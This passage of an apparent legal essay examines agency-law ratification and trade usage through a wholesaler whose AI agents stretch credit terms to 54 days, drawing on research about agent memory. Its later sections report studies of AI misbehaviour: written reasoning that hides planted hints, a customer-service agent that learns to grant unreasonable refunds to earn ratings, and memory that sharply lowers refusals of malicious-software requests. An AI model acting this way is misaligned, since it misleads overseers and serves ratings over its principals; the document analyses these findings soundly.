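The orders' practical effects also help explain the results. Taft's order preserved Congress's choice, because Congress could reopen the land if it disagreed but could not easily recover land that had passed into private hands. The Commission's orders could devastate a company and its shareholders, and the Court expected a clear instruction before it would find such a power. The wholesaler's agents would have followed Taft's example if they had kept credit at 30 days and asked the owners whether they wanted to offer more.

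Later events in the two cases also differed. In *Midwest Oil*, the Court found that a 1910 statute authorizing withdrawals did not repudiate the earlier ones. In *Sloan*, a Senate committee had written in 1975 that it expected the Commission to use a different procedure, with notice and a hearing, for long suspensions.

The justices differed on how much weight to give knowledge. Justice Blackmun, in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan*, agreed with the result but thought that Congress's acceptance of the practice in 1964 "blunts" the statute's literal wording. His view has some force where the wording is vague, as it is in the wholesaler's mandate. If the agents could show that all the owners had discussed 54-day terms and left them in place, *Midwest Oil* would support them. If the mandate set a written limit of 30 days, they would need much stronger evidence.

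### Totals on a dashboard and entries in a log

The dashboard that shows only sales totals is the easiest case, because owners cannot acquiesce in or ratify terms they know nothing about.

The case is harder if the dashboard also shows the bank balance. Attentive owners might notice that the $800,000 tied up in longer credit is missing from the bank and ask why. If they do not ask, they have been careless, and an outsider might argue that they ignored facts that called for investigation. The agents cannot easily make that argument, because they had the information and a duty to report it. The owners' failure to ask is also weak evidence that they thought 54 days was ordinary.

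The owners may have asked for a dashboard that shows only totals. Section 8.06 of the Restatement concerns consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, and it excuses an agent from disclosing facts that the principal "does not wish to know". By analogy, owners who tell the agents not to bother them with credit terms have less reason to complain later. But the timing matters a lot, because owners who asked for a short report in the first year, when every customer had 30 days to pay, were not asking to remain ignorant of a later change.

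Now suppose the agents do disclose the new terms, but in one entry among 100,000 logged decisions. At one minute per entry, an owner would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read the log. The reasoning in *Sloan* fits this closely, because the entry shows that the owners could have found the information, but not that they did. It would be different if the agents had put "customers now have 34 days to pay, up from 30" at the top of a monthly summary.

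A real chance to correct an error has more legal weight than access to a record of it. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 49 states have enacted, which lets a user reverse some mistaken purchases by an automated agent if the system offered no way to prevent or correct the error. Stern and Greenwood advise companies to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final, and suggest that a customer who could have corrected an error but did not has arguably ratified the purchase. Someone who sees "100 mugs" on a confirmation screen and lets the order proceed has had such a chance. The wholesaler's owners would not have had one if their agents had only given them access to the log.

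It may not be enough for one owner to have read the entry, either. The Senate committee in *Sloan* knew about the practice and approved it, but the committee was not Congress. If the wholesaler has five owners who must decide together, the fact that one of them read an entry does not show what the five accepted.

### Owners who cannot judge the terms

Some owners will read "54 days" at the top of a summary without knowing whether that is generous.

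Agency law requires a principal to know the facts, and it does not generally protect a principal from its own poor judgment. However, section 8.06 requires an agent seeking consent to disclose the facts that it should know "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". For owners without expertise, these include the previous terms, what competitors offer and how much money the change ties up, all of which the agents may have at hand.

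If the agents know that the owners do not understand credit terms, they cannot reasonably interpret the owners' silence as approval of those terms. More capable agents have a heavier duty to explain, because principals are likely to delegate the subjects they understand least. That duty ends once the agents have explained in plain language that competitors give 30 days and that the longer terms tie up $800,000. If the owners still say nothing, their silence is reasonable evidence that they accept the longer terms.

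### Owners for whom objecting is costly

Owners may understand the terms and still stay silent because objecting would hurt them. By the end of the sixth year, some shops may be unable to pay in 30 days. If the owners insisted on that deadline, those shops might close and leave their bills unpaid.

DeMott describes how American law handles a similar problem. Suppose an agent lends a principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. Filing the claim treats the loan as valid against the borrower, but it does not release the agent from liability, because the principal was trying to limit a loss the agent had caused. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving its rights against the agent.

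Company law has a similar requirement. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, stockholder approval excuses disloyal acts only if it follows full disclosure and is "knowing and uncoerced". Owners who had to choose between 54-day terms and a wave of unpaid bills did not choose freely.

Almost every objection involves some burden, even if only an awkward email, so silence would hardly ever count if any burden excused it. A sensible test is whether the agents' unauthorized act created the burden. The owners can also protect themselves by telling the agents that they will honor existing orders to avoid losses, but that they do not approve the terms and want 30 days on new accounts. They generally cannot tell the shops that they accept the sales but reject the credit period, because most legal systems do not let a principal hold an outsider to only the favorable parts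 of a deal.

### An AI reviewer that approves for the owners

The owners may decide they have no time to read reports and assign an AI reviewer to check the agents' decisions. If the reviewer marks the 54-day terms "approved", have the owners approved them?

The effect of a reviewer's approval depends first on who gave the reviewer its power. If the owners told it to approve credit terms of up to 60 days, its approval of 54-day terms is within their limit, and they need not know about each decision. If they told it to approve terms of up to 45 days, it had no authority to approve 54, and the owners would have to ratify the reviewer's act as well as the agents'. If the agents set up the reviewer themselves, it cannot give them powers they did not have. In each case the authority has to come from something the owners said, did or knowingly accepted.

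The reviewer may also have had a narrower job, such as receiving reports. DeMott distinguishes an agent's knowledge from a formal notification, which takes effect against the principal if the agent who gets it has authority to receive it. By analogy, if the owners named the reviewer to receive reports, agents that sent it a full account of the credit terms would have a good defense against a charge of concealment. But the agents still could not claim that the owners personally regarded 54 days as ordinary.

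It is also unclear what such a reviewer "knows". In the 2026 essay *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the contract law scholar David Hoffman separates two records an AI agent might leave. A provenance record covers what the agent received, what it had authority to do, which tools it used and what it committed to. A fidelity record would be a reliable account of why it acted. Hoffman considers the technology for provenance records well advanced but doubts that fidelity records exist for most current models. He cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, in which researchers planted hints that changed the model's answers. Its written reasoning mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time.

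Asking the reviewer later does not solve the problem. A human manager who approved the terms may remember the decision, however imperfectly. Hoffman argues that an AI agent asked why it agreed to something produces "a fresh sentence, composed in the asking", and may produce a different one the next day. If the reviewer now says it compared 54 days with competitors' practice, that is poor evidence that it did so at the time.

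One could reply that courts don't need to know what the reviewer was thinking. Hoffman discusses Daniel Gervais and John Nay's argument that contract law has always judged people by what they communicate, not what they privately think. He only partly agrees, because courts sometimes ask what the parties understood when a contract is ambiguous. He also points out that whether an agent could bind its principal is a separate question from what the resulting agreement means. His sample contract clause would keep agents' logs and reasoning out of disputes over meaning but allow them in disputes over authority.

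His distinction applies well to the reviewer. A provenance record can show that the owners let it approve up to 60 days, that it received the correct figure and that it approved 54, which is enough to establish that the agents had permission. But a model jury instruction requires a "conscious and affirmative decision", which presupposes a mind, and courts have yet to work out how the instruction applies to software. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a 2026 podcast, lists authority and ratification among the new legal questions that AI agents may raise. The association is helping to develop a technical standard for recording the legal terms of agents' transactions, and it acknowledges that the standard does not solve problems of authority.

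The reviewer's approval is weaker evidence of what the mandate meant. The owners may have set the 60-day limit to guard against disaster, without thinking 54 days was ordinary. To find out, an auditor would have to ask them or locate a record of what they considered when they set the limit.

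## Industry usage as an outside standard

Owners who ask for "ordinary commercial terms" may well mean the terms that other wholesalers offer. An auditor could compare the agents' terms with those instead of with the agents' own log. Suppose 20 other wholesalers serve the same region, and 16 give shops 30 days to pay while the other four give up to 45. This wholesaler's 54 days falls outside that range, and its agents can't change that by making more sales on the same terms.

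A practice is a usage of trade only if firms across the trade regularly follow it, so one organization cannot easily create one alone. In principle, that makes usage a better check on the organization than its own record. How much better depends on whether a court or an auditor can find out what the trade does, and on why firms follow the practice.

### How courts establish a usage

Bernstein studied the 173 sales cases from 1970 to 2007 that a standard digest lists under the Code's trade usage provision. She wrote to at least one lawyer in each case to ask for documents, and obtained much of the record on usage in 63 cases. For another 40, the published opinions described the evidence well enough to use. Her findings about evidence come from these 103 cases.

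Bernstein found that parties seldom proved a usage with expert witnesses, written trade codes or figures showing how common the practice was, though defenders of the Code had assumed they would.

| Evidence of the usage | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Testimony from the parties or their employees, and nothing else | 68.4% of trials that found a usage |
| Any witness from outside the parties | 31.5% of trials that found a usage |
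| A trade code or similar publication that the court admitted | 6% of cases |
| Statistics on how regularly the trade followed the practice | No cases |

The records often did not show whether an outside witness testified as an expert or as a fact witness. Bernstein counted both, so experts appeared in at most 31.5% of those trials.

A 1974 Montana case shows how little evidence can establish a trade usage. The parties disputed whether sellers of used farm machinery customarily gave a warranty. One of the defendant's employees, who had worked with farm machinery for 40 years, answered "no" when asked whether it was customary to warrant used combines. Another described the company's policy and agreed that it was "pretty much standard" in the business. The court found that selling used machinery without a warranty was a usage of the trade.

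Someone with 40 years in a trade may know its habits very well, and testimony from an interested witness can be true. But Bernstein also noticed that many witnesses spoke of "my usage" or their own firm's usage, and that courts missed the difference. A court that misses it treats one firm's habit as the practice of a whole trade. If the wholesaler's agents tell an auditor that 54 days is normal among wholesalers, the auditor is still relying on the agents' account.

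Courts found a usage in 85% of the trials where the only testimony came from the parties themselves and in 73% of those with an outside witness or a trade code, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parties who alleged a usage to oppose summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute, succeeded 70.6% of the time. In 83.3% of those successes, their only evidence of the usage was a sworn statement from one of their own employees.

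The study covers only disputes that ended in a reported decision, and those may be unusual. If two sides present rival experts and the trial court believes one of them, the loser has little reason to appeal, because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The digest could therefore be missing such cases. Bernstein accepts that she can't rule this out, but she doubts that it explains her results. In about three-quarters of her cases, the side opposing the usage argued that the evidence was legally inadmissible, not that it was too weak, so weak evidence is unlikely to be why those cases were reported.

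### The case for relying on usage anyway

The fullest defense of the Code's approach is Kraus and Walt's *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (1999), written 16 years before this study in reply to Bernstein's earlier work. It compares the Code's approach with a "plain meaning" rule, under which courts give words their common meaning and ignore commercial practice.

They concede that courts will probably make more mistakes under the Code. A judge who applies plain meaning can go wrong only by misunderstanding a word's common meaning. Under the Code, a judge can also choose the wrong trade or locality, and so interpret the word by the habits of people unconnected to the parties.

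In return, merchants can write shorter contracts. A trade's terms carry a lot of detail that its members understand without thinking, some of which might be hard to list in advance. Under a plain meaning rule, merchants must spell out that detail or settle for a less suitable term. Kraus and Walt argue that critics counted the cost of errors and ignored this saving. The better rule is the one with the lower total cost of errors and drafting.

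For example, suppose that merchants in a trade sign 1,000 contracts a year, and that relying on usage saves $200 in drafting on each, or $200,000 in all. Suppose also that each contract a court misreads because of usage costs the parties $10,000. The merchants then break even if courts misread 2% of the contracts. At 1%, the errors cost $100,000, so relying on usage saves money overall. At 3%, the errors cost $300,000, and the merchants would do better under plain meaning.

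Bernstein's study refutes the belief that parties routinely prove usages with objective evidence. Kraus and Walt had named expert testimony and statistics as the two main methods of proof, although they acknowledged in a footnote that expert testimony was surprisingly rare. The study also gives good reason to think that the error rate is higher than the Code's defenders supposed, but it does not measure that rate. Nobody knows the true usage in each case, and a court that relied on one employee's word may still have been right.

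The study's evidence on drafting costs is less direct. If merchants were leaving gaps and relying on usage to fill them, many disputes should be about gaps. Only 9.9% of the cases involved gaps, and none concerned a remote event the parties had not bothered to address. Parties more often cited an alleged usage to reinterpret a specific clause, such as one requiring a minimum of 31,000 tons a year. Bernstein infers that the Code may even raise drafting costs, because careful parties have to protect each clause against usages that someone might allege later.

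Gaps cause few lawsuits, but Bernstein doubts that this is because merchants easily fill them from usage. She points to the many disputes over what written trade terms mean. If merchants can't agree on the customary meaning of "first quality" when it is in the contract, it would be odd for them to agree easily on customs that nobody wrote down. Her argument is reasonable but does not settle the question, since no one has observed the contracts that merchants would have written under the other rule.

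Kraus and Walt also distinguish the general approach from the Code's version of it. Legislatures could require expert support or written industry codes, or give these disputes to specialist courts or juries of merchants. They suggest that if two parties' conduct toward each other is more likely than general trade practice to reflect mere goodwill, courts could demand stronger proof before relying on it. Regular observance alone might establish a usage of trade, while an organization citing its own course of dealing or course of performance would also need expert testimony.

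Even Llewellyn, who put usage into the Code, would have limited its role. Bernstein quotes his comments on an early draft, in which he gave priority to the terms the parties had looked over and bargained about. For everything else, he wanted courts to look to the general law and "the fair and balanced usage of the particular trade". The wholesaler's owners never considered how much time customers should have to pay, so the trade's practice is relevant to their mandate even on this more cautious view.

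### Whether a trade agrees on its own practice

A trade usage has to exist before a court can find it. In *The Myth of Trade Usages*, Bernstein (2018) summarizes her research on American trade associations that tried to write down their customs in the early twentieth century. People in these trades dealt with each other repeatedly in similar goods, so shared customs should have been common.

Hay merchants could not agree on what a "bale" was. A large bale in New York differed from a large bale in the western states, and some merchants defined bales by size while others used weight. One merchant suggested a "reasonable time" as the deadline for requesting certain freight charges, which others ridiculed. Their alternatives ranged from ten days after payment of the freight bill to nine months. Textile merchants, who had worked within three blocks of lower Manhattan for over 30 years, took 18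 years to produce 39 pages of rules.

Bernstein found similar disagreement in a survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s. Of those asked, 72% said there were unwritten practices they expected others to follow, but none could immediately give an example. After further prompting, 65% offered one. Half of these examples were already in the industry's written rules, and most of the rest were maxims such as "my word is my bond".

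She says that her findings may not be extensive enough to disprove the existence of trade usages. Kraus and Walt read the historical part of this work as evidence that strong local customs existed. Courts applying the Code need to determine only what a term means in a particular place or trade, so the difference between New York and Chicago bales matters only if a New Yorker was dealing with a Chicagoan. Kraus and Walt also argue that an imprecise custom can be useful. Hay merchants disagreed about whether a "carload" was ten tons or twelve, but a seller who delivered eight had plainly not delivered a carload.

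That reply works well for local terms and less well for the Amarillo survey, whose traders were in one area. It also suggests a realistic way to check the wholesaler against the trade. Even if the auditor finds no single figure that counts as ordinary, they may still be able to say that 54 days is too long.

Even accurate figures on trade practice can mislead. In an example from Bernstein's study, a contract calls for 100 bales of hay a month. The price of hay jumps, and the seller delivers only 85, claiming that the trade treats quantities as approximate. The seller's survey of 100 such contracts shows that buyers accepted 80 bales in a third of them, 100 in another third and 120 in the rest. The survey seems to show a usage of allowing 20 bales either way, but the traders may have been regular partners who balanced short deliveries against long ones, so that a buyer who accepted 80 bales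 in one month got 120 in the next. In that case, none of them would have agreed to let a seller keep 15 bales because the price had gone up.

The same mistake is possible with credit. Suppose an auditor finds that shops across the region pay after about 45 days. The wholesalers may have agreed to 45 days, or they may have agreed to 30 and tolerate late payment from customers they trust. The auditor would have to see their contracts to know which. Bernstein notes that many business contracts are confidential, and that firms may fear that asking about competitors' terms will look like anticompetitive behavior.

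According to Gillette (2004), in *The Law Merchant in the Modern Age*, decisions under the UN sales convention have tended to consider claims of custom only where the custom depends on facts that the parties can observe and a tribunal can verify. He thinks this leaves a fairly small role for usage but keeps tribunals within their competence. A custom that payment is due 30 days after delivery passes this test, because delivery notes and invoices show both dates. A custom of giving reliable customers longer to pay fails it, because a tribunal would have to decide which customers a wholesaler had reason to trust.

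### Usages that outlast their purpose

Gillette's account of default rules treats usages as a source of terms that most merchants would choose, but Gillette also pointed out that usages may persist after they have stopped being useful. A usage can therefore be widespread and easy to prove but reflect what merchants once found convenient, which may differ from what they would choose now.

Suppose wholesalers began giving shops 30 days to pay when bills and checks went by mail. Shops can now pay in seconds, and many wholesalers might prefer ten days. But the first wholesaler to change may lose customers to the others, so each waits and the 30-day period stays. Kraus and Walt give similar reasons why traders might keep using an inferior set of legal rules: changing is expensive, people have to learn the new rules, and a rule is more useful to each trader when others use it too.

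A court may investigate a trade's practice once, and later courts may treat its finding as settled even though the practice has changed. Scholars call this encrustation. Kraus and Walt regard it as a potentially serious problem, but Bernstein found it quite uncommon for courts to cite a usage established in another case, so this form of encrustation may be rare. She is more concerned that a court may read a slightly altered version of a familiar clause in light of the old usage and undo the change the parties wanted.

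A departure from trade practice calls for an explanation but is not always a fault. If the wholesaler's agents had cut the period to ten days and offered a discount in return, they would also have been outside the regional range, but the owners might have been pleased. The agents instead lengthened the period, so they need to show what the owners gained from giving customers more credit.

### When the whole trade falls short

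Under the Code, merchants who cut corners can't defeat a usage that "decent dealers" follow. But a court can't identify such a usage just by counting dealers, because it first has to decide which ones are decent.

Courts can also reject a dishonest practice that has become standard, but someone has to challenge it. Older law required the party relying on a custom to show that it was reasonable. Under the official comments that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, commercial acceptance is enough to establish reasonableness unless the other side shows otherwise. If every wholesaler in the region added a $15 "handling charge" for work that nobody did, a shop could still challenge the charge, but it would have to persuade the court that the charge was dishonest.

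Negligence law gives common practice less weight. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers. The court concluded that a prudent master who heard the forecasts would have taken shelter.

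The tug owners could say that most of the industry did not supply radios either. Hand replied that common practice is usually prudent but is never the measure of prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap and worked well enough, so the owners were liable for not providing them. Rothman (2007) notes in *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property* that scholars still debate whether following an industry's customary precautions should be a complete defense, some evidence of care or no defense at all.

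Courts use custom for different purposes in contract and negligence cases. In a contract case, the court decides what the parties meant, and people often mean what their trade usually means, even if the usual practice is not the best one. In a negligence case, the court decides whether someone took reasonable care, and everyone in an industry can be careless in the same way.

The wholesaler's owners could ask both whether 54 days was an ordinary commercial term and whether the agents were careful in giving it. If all 20 competitors gave 54 days, the agents would have a strong argument on the first question. They could still have been careless if they didn't check whether their customers could pay. Pointing out that competitors don't check either would be a weak defense if a credit check takes an agent two seconds and costs ten cents.

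In copyright law, a cautious habit can become an obligation. Film and television producers commonly get permission for any copyrighted work they show on screen, even where the law would probably let them use it for free, because permission is cheaper than a lawsuit. In one case, a poster was visible in the background of a television comedy for less than 30 seconds. The producers argued that this was fair use, which needs no permission. The appeals court rejected the argument, relying on the industry's custom of paying for such works. Rothman thinks the producers would probably have won if the court had ignored the custom.

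Producers had adopted the custom to avoid litigation, and the court then treated it as a guide to what the law required. Each producer who follows a custom out of caution therefore adds to the evidence against those who don't. Powerful firms can also shape a custom in their own favor. Rothman describes guidelines on copying for classroom use that large publishers and a few authors' organizations negotiated in the 1970s with little or no input from teachers and students. Congress never enacted them, but they strongly influence how courts decide what copying is fair.

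In deciding how much a custom should count, Rothman considers why it developed and how well it represents the people it affects. An auditor could do the same with credit terms. If wholesalers give 30 days because longer credit led to unpaid bills, the owners can learn something useful about risk from that practice. They can learn much less from it if the largest wholesaler set the period and the others copied it.

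### When many firms use the same models

Agreement among firms is persuasive partly because the firms reached it separately. If 100 wholesalers each set their own credit terms and most chose 30 days, one firm's mistake would hardly affect what is usual across the group. But if they all left the decision to agents built on the same AI model, a tendency in that model could affect all 100 at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each wholesaler's payment period typically misses the period its owners would have preferred by 10 days, sometimes too long and sometimes too short. An auditor averages the periods at *n* wholesalers in the hope that the misses cancel out. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation (measured as variance) that all the firms have in common because they use the same model. The typical error in the average is then

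10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) days.

| Share of variation in common (*ρ*) | Typical error in the average of 100 firms | Number of independent firms that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 day | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 days | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 days | 2 |
| 1 | 10 days | 1 |

If half the variation is shared, 100 wholesalers are about as informative as two independent ones. Surveying 1,000 would not help, because averaging removes only the mistakes that firms make separately. The error would still be about 7.1 days.

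A survey of the trade is more informative if firms use several models, but only to a degree. If the firms are divided equally among three models with unrelated errors, and every agent follows its model, the survey provides as much evidence as three independent opinions. A survey of real firms would provide more than that, but less than one independent opinion per firm, because owners give different instructions and agents face different customers.

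Agents can also come to agree by adjusting to each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a coordination game. In the basic version, 24 agents built on the same language model repeatedly met in random pairs. Each picked a name from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and were not told they belonged to a larger group.

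The groups settled on a shared name without central direction in tests of all four models. The groups also adopted some names more often than chance would predict, even where agents choosing alone, with no history, showed no preference among them. The bias came from the agents' interaction, so testing one agent by itself would not have revealed which convention the group would reach.

The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched from the established name to the new one. The size needed varied widely with the model and the two names involved.

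This is good evidence that language model agents can form a convention that nobody chose, and that a minority can overturn it. It is weaker evidence about how they would set business terms. The names in the game were arbitrary, and an agent gained only by matching its partner. A wholesaler that gives longer credit because others do has to fund it, and may never see what its competitors offer. The closest parallel is with practices where agreement matters more than content, such as invoice formats or the meaning of delivery codes. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier.

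Even so, a shared habit could become a usage of trade. The Code requires a practice regular enough to justify an expectation, but it doesn't require firms to have adopted the practice independently. If agents at most wholesalers gave 54 days, a shop could reasonably expect 54 days from the next one, even if a single model had made that choice for all of them.

The owners, by contrast, want to know whether 54 days is a sensible reading of their mandate, and agreement among copies of the same model adds little to what they already know from their own agents. The company that supplies the model may also be able to change the industry norm, which a single wholesaler cannot do. If an update makes its agents more generous with credit, payment periods could lengthen across the trade within weeks. The wholesaler's terms would then look ordinary again, although no owner had decided to lend customers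 more.

An auditor can get more independent evidence from wholesalers run by people, or by agents built on unrelated models, than from another 50 firms that use the same model. Contracts from before the trade adopted AI agents would also help, as would a written trade code whose drafters had argued over credit terms, though either could be out of date. As more firms hand these decisions to agents, fewer independent comparisons will be available, so an owner who wants one later may need to record the trade's current terms now.

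## How AI agents turn accepted conduct into precedent

In the disputes so far, a record of past conduct is evidence shown to a court or an auditor. An AI agent can also use the record to decide what to do next. If the wholesaler's agents look up earlier sales before they set credit terms, a shop may get 34 days to pay because the last shop did. The log will then show a consistent practice, partly because the agents copied earlier terms.

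### How an agent acquires precedents

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Companies usually don't change the weights while an agent is working, so the model itself learns nothing from a sale. The agent learns through a memory outside the model. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of such memories, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's next action as depending on its standing instructions, its current observations and what it retrieves from memory. Two agents with the same model and mandate can therefore behave differently if their memories differ.

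For a wholesaler's agent, the process might work like this:

1. **Store.** After a sale, the agent saves the customer's request, the terms it gave and the outcome.
2. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the stored requests whose numbers are closest.
3. **Distill.** The model reads several of those records and writes a general rule, such as "regular customers get 34 days".
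4. **Act.** The agent decides with the mandate, the new request and the retrieved records or rules in front of it.
5. **Store again.** The new sale joins the memory and may turn up in the next search.

Some agents skip the third step and work directly from the records. An agent's records resemble a court's collection of decided cases, and its rules resemble the principles that a textbook writer extracts from them. But a court also asks whether the earlier court had the authority to decide, while the search in step 2 ranks records only by similarity to the new request. Unless someone adds a check for authority, an unauthorized sale is as likely to come up as an authorized one.

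When an agent retrieves a past task that resembles its new one, its output tends to resemble the old output. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this "experience-following." If the old output was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again. In tests, a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks when the researchers put errors into its starting memory, even though the memory did not change after that.

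This habit could produce the wholesaler's figures. Suppose that, from the second year, the agents set each month's credit period at the average time customers took to pay the month before. Nine customers in ten pay on the due date, the tenth takes 10% longer, and the agents accept every payment. With a 30-day period, the average is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 33 = 30.3 days, so the next month's period is 1% longer. If this continues for five years, the period reaches 54.5 days, although no agent decided that customers should have more time. In a contract, accepting those late payments would probably waive the due date rather than change it.

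Copying also affects how much a long record proves. In *Nanakuli*, Shell's conduct on two occasions out of two was persuasive because Shell decided each time whether to protect its customer. A thousand sales on the same terms may reflect only one decision if the agents copied the terms of the first sale into the other 999.

The wording of a precedent also matters. *Decision Context* (2026), a study of how stored lessons change agents' behavior, reports that models repeatedly complied more with memories written as directives. "Give customers 34 days" may therefore influence an agent more than "the last customer got 34 days", although only the second states a fact. A stored rule can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory, either because the rule comes up in a case it does not fit or because it overrides something the agent was already doing correctly.

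An agent could guard against outdated precedents by checking them against their source, but it may skip this when its effort is limited. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited memories containing a constraint that no longer applied. Agents that could use four of their six actions for checking looked at the source record in 88.7% of cases, while those that could use only two rarely did. If the wholesaler's owners changed their instructions, busy agents might likewise keep following the old ones as they remember them.

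### How a deleted rule can come back

Suppose an auditor finds the rule "give regular customers an extra week" in the agents' memory and deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain why the rule may return:

1. Before the deletion, the agents retrieve the rule whenever a regular customer places an order.
2. They make 40 sales with an extra week to pay and store the records.
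3. The auditor deletes the rule, but the 40 records stay in memory.
4. The next time the model distills rules, it reads some of those records, finds that regular customers get an extra week, and writes the rule again.

The new rule will look well supported because 40 sales fit it, but they fit only because the agents were following the old rule. Any other rules the model had already derived from those sales also remain in place unless the auditor finds and deletes them.

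Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction" and split the risk in a single round of distillation into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the model reads at least one record made with a faulty rule in view, *α* the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and *η* the chance that the rule goes into permanent memory. The chance of all three is

*q* × *α* × *η*.

If these were 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance would be 10% in each round. Over ten such independent rounds, the chance of at least one faulty rule getting back into memory would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An auditor can block this route by reducing any of the three to zero, for example by keeping the 40 sales out of later distillation (*q* = 0) or by rejecting every faulty rule before the agents store it (*η* = 0).

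Wang and colleagues' evidence that errors reproduce in this way is suggestive but not conclusive. They flagged a rule as faulty if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may have retrieved certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old rules and their descendants look faulty. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only an association, not that the old errors caused the new ones.

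### Keeping rules or throwing them away

The same researchers have firmer evidence on whether agents should keep their own rules at all. They compared two versions of an agent that could write guidance for the task at hand. One discarded the guidance afterward, and the other stored it for later tasks. Both kept records of what they had done. After ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, the researchers tested both versions on new tasks, either household chores in a text-based simulation or purchases from a simulated online shop.

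| Model | Tasks | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points. These figures measure task success, not faithfulness to principals. An agent that won more orders by offering 54 days' credit would score well on a test that counted sales, even if its owners strongly objected to the terms.

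Reviewing rules before storing them helped in one test but not in another. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, the success rate of a shopping agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of screened rules to an agent that normally discarded its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule that passes review can still interfere with a later task.

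One reason is that a rule may be passed on without the conditions that made it sensible. If the agents gave a shop 45 days because of a flood, the record of the sale may mention the flood, but a summary might include only the rule that shops can have 45 days. Labor arbitrators avoid this mistake when they limit a practice to the circumstances that produced it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this loss of conditions was one cause of a broader decline in performance. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When the model revised its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles by the tenth round, but it still solved all of them when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once. Because the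 solutions were the same in both cases, the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

More capable models also declined, though from a higher level. In a longer test where agents managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles with no memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% with no memory, 58% at its peak and 48% at the end, so its memory was still useful. In other tests, agents that kept the original records generally did about as well as agents that turned them into lessons, and sometimes much better. An auditor who wants to know the wholesaler's practice should likewise start with the sales records and treat the agents' summary of them with caution.

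### Refusals and refunds

An agent can do worse at its tasks without crossing anyone's limits. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory also weakens an agent's limits. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B first worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and stored what it had learned. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious software. It refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the memory and 87 (54.4%) with it.

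The drop is large, but it comes from one model with one set of memories. Only in the test with memory did the researchers tell the model that it could learn from earlier successful tasks, so some of the change may have come from that encouragement rather than from the lessons. Nobody had told the model to relax its standards on malicious software in either test.

A second experiment is closer to the wholesaler's situation. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which another AI model played the customers and rated the replies. Before each reply, the service agent saw how often each kind of action had earned a high rating, and examples of past successes and failures. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its conduct was stable at first, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable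 refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

With only ten test requests at each check, one different answer moves the result by ten points, and a single simulation cannot show how often this would happen. Still, the episode illustrates a serious problem with treating success as a sign of approval. The customer was pleased with the refund, but the business paid for it. Similarly, the wholesaler's customers would happily accept 54 days' credit, and the agents would learn nothing from that about what the owners wanted.

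Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented histories in which questionable actions had usually gone well. In one medical case, a model reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Across 40 cases, an average of 71.8% of the models' replies were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the figure to 51.4%.

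*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models, again with 40 cases, ten in each of four fields. In customer service, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe replies without a memory but gave them in all ten cases with one. Nine other models gave unsafe replies in 90% or 100% of customer service cases with a memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any field, with or without the memory. Reminders worked unevenly, and cut GPT-5.2's unsafe replies from 100% to zero in sales but left them at 100% in customer service.

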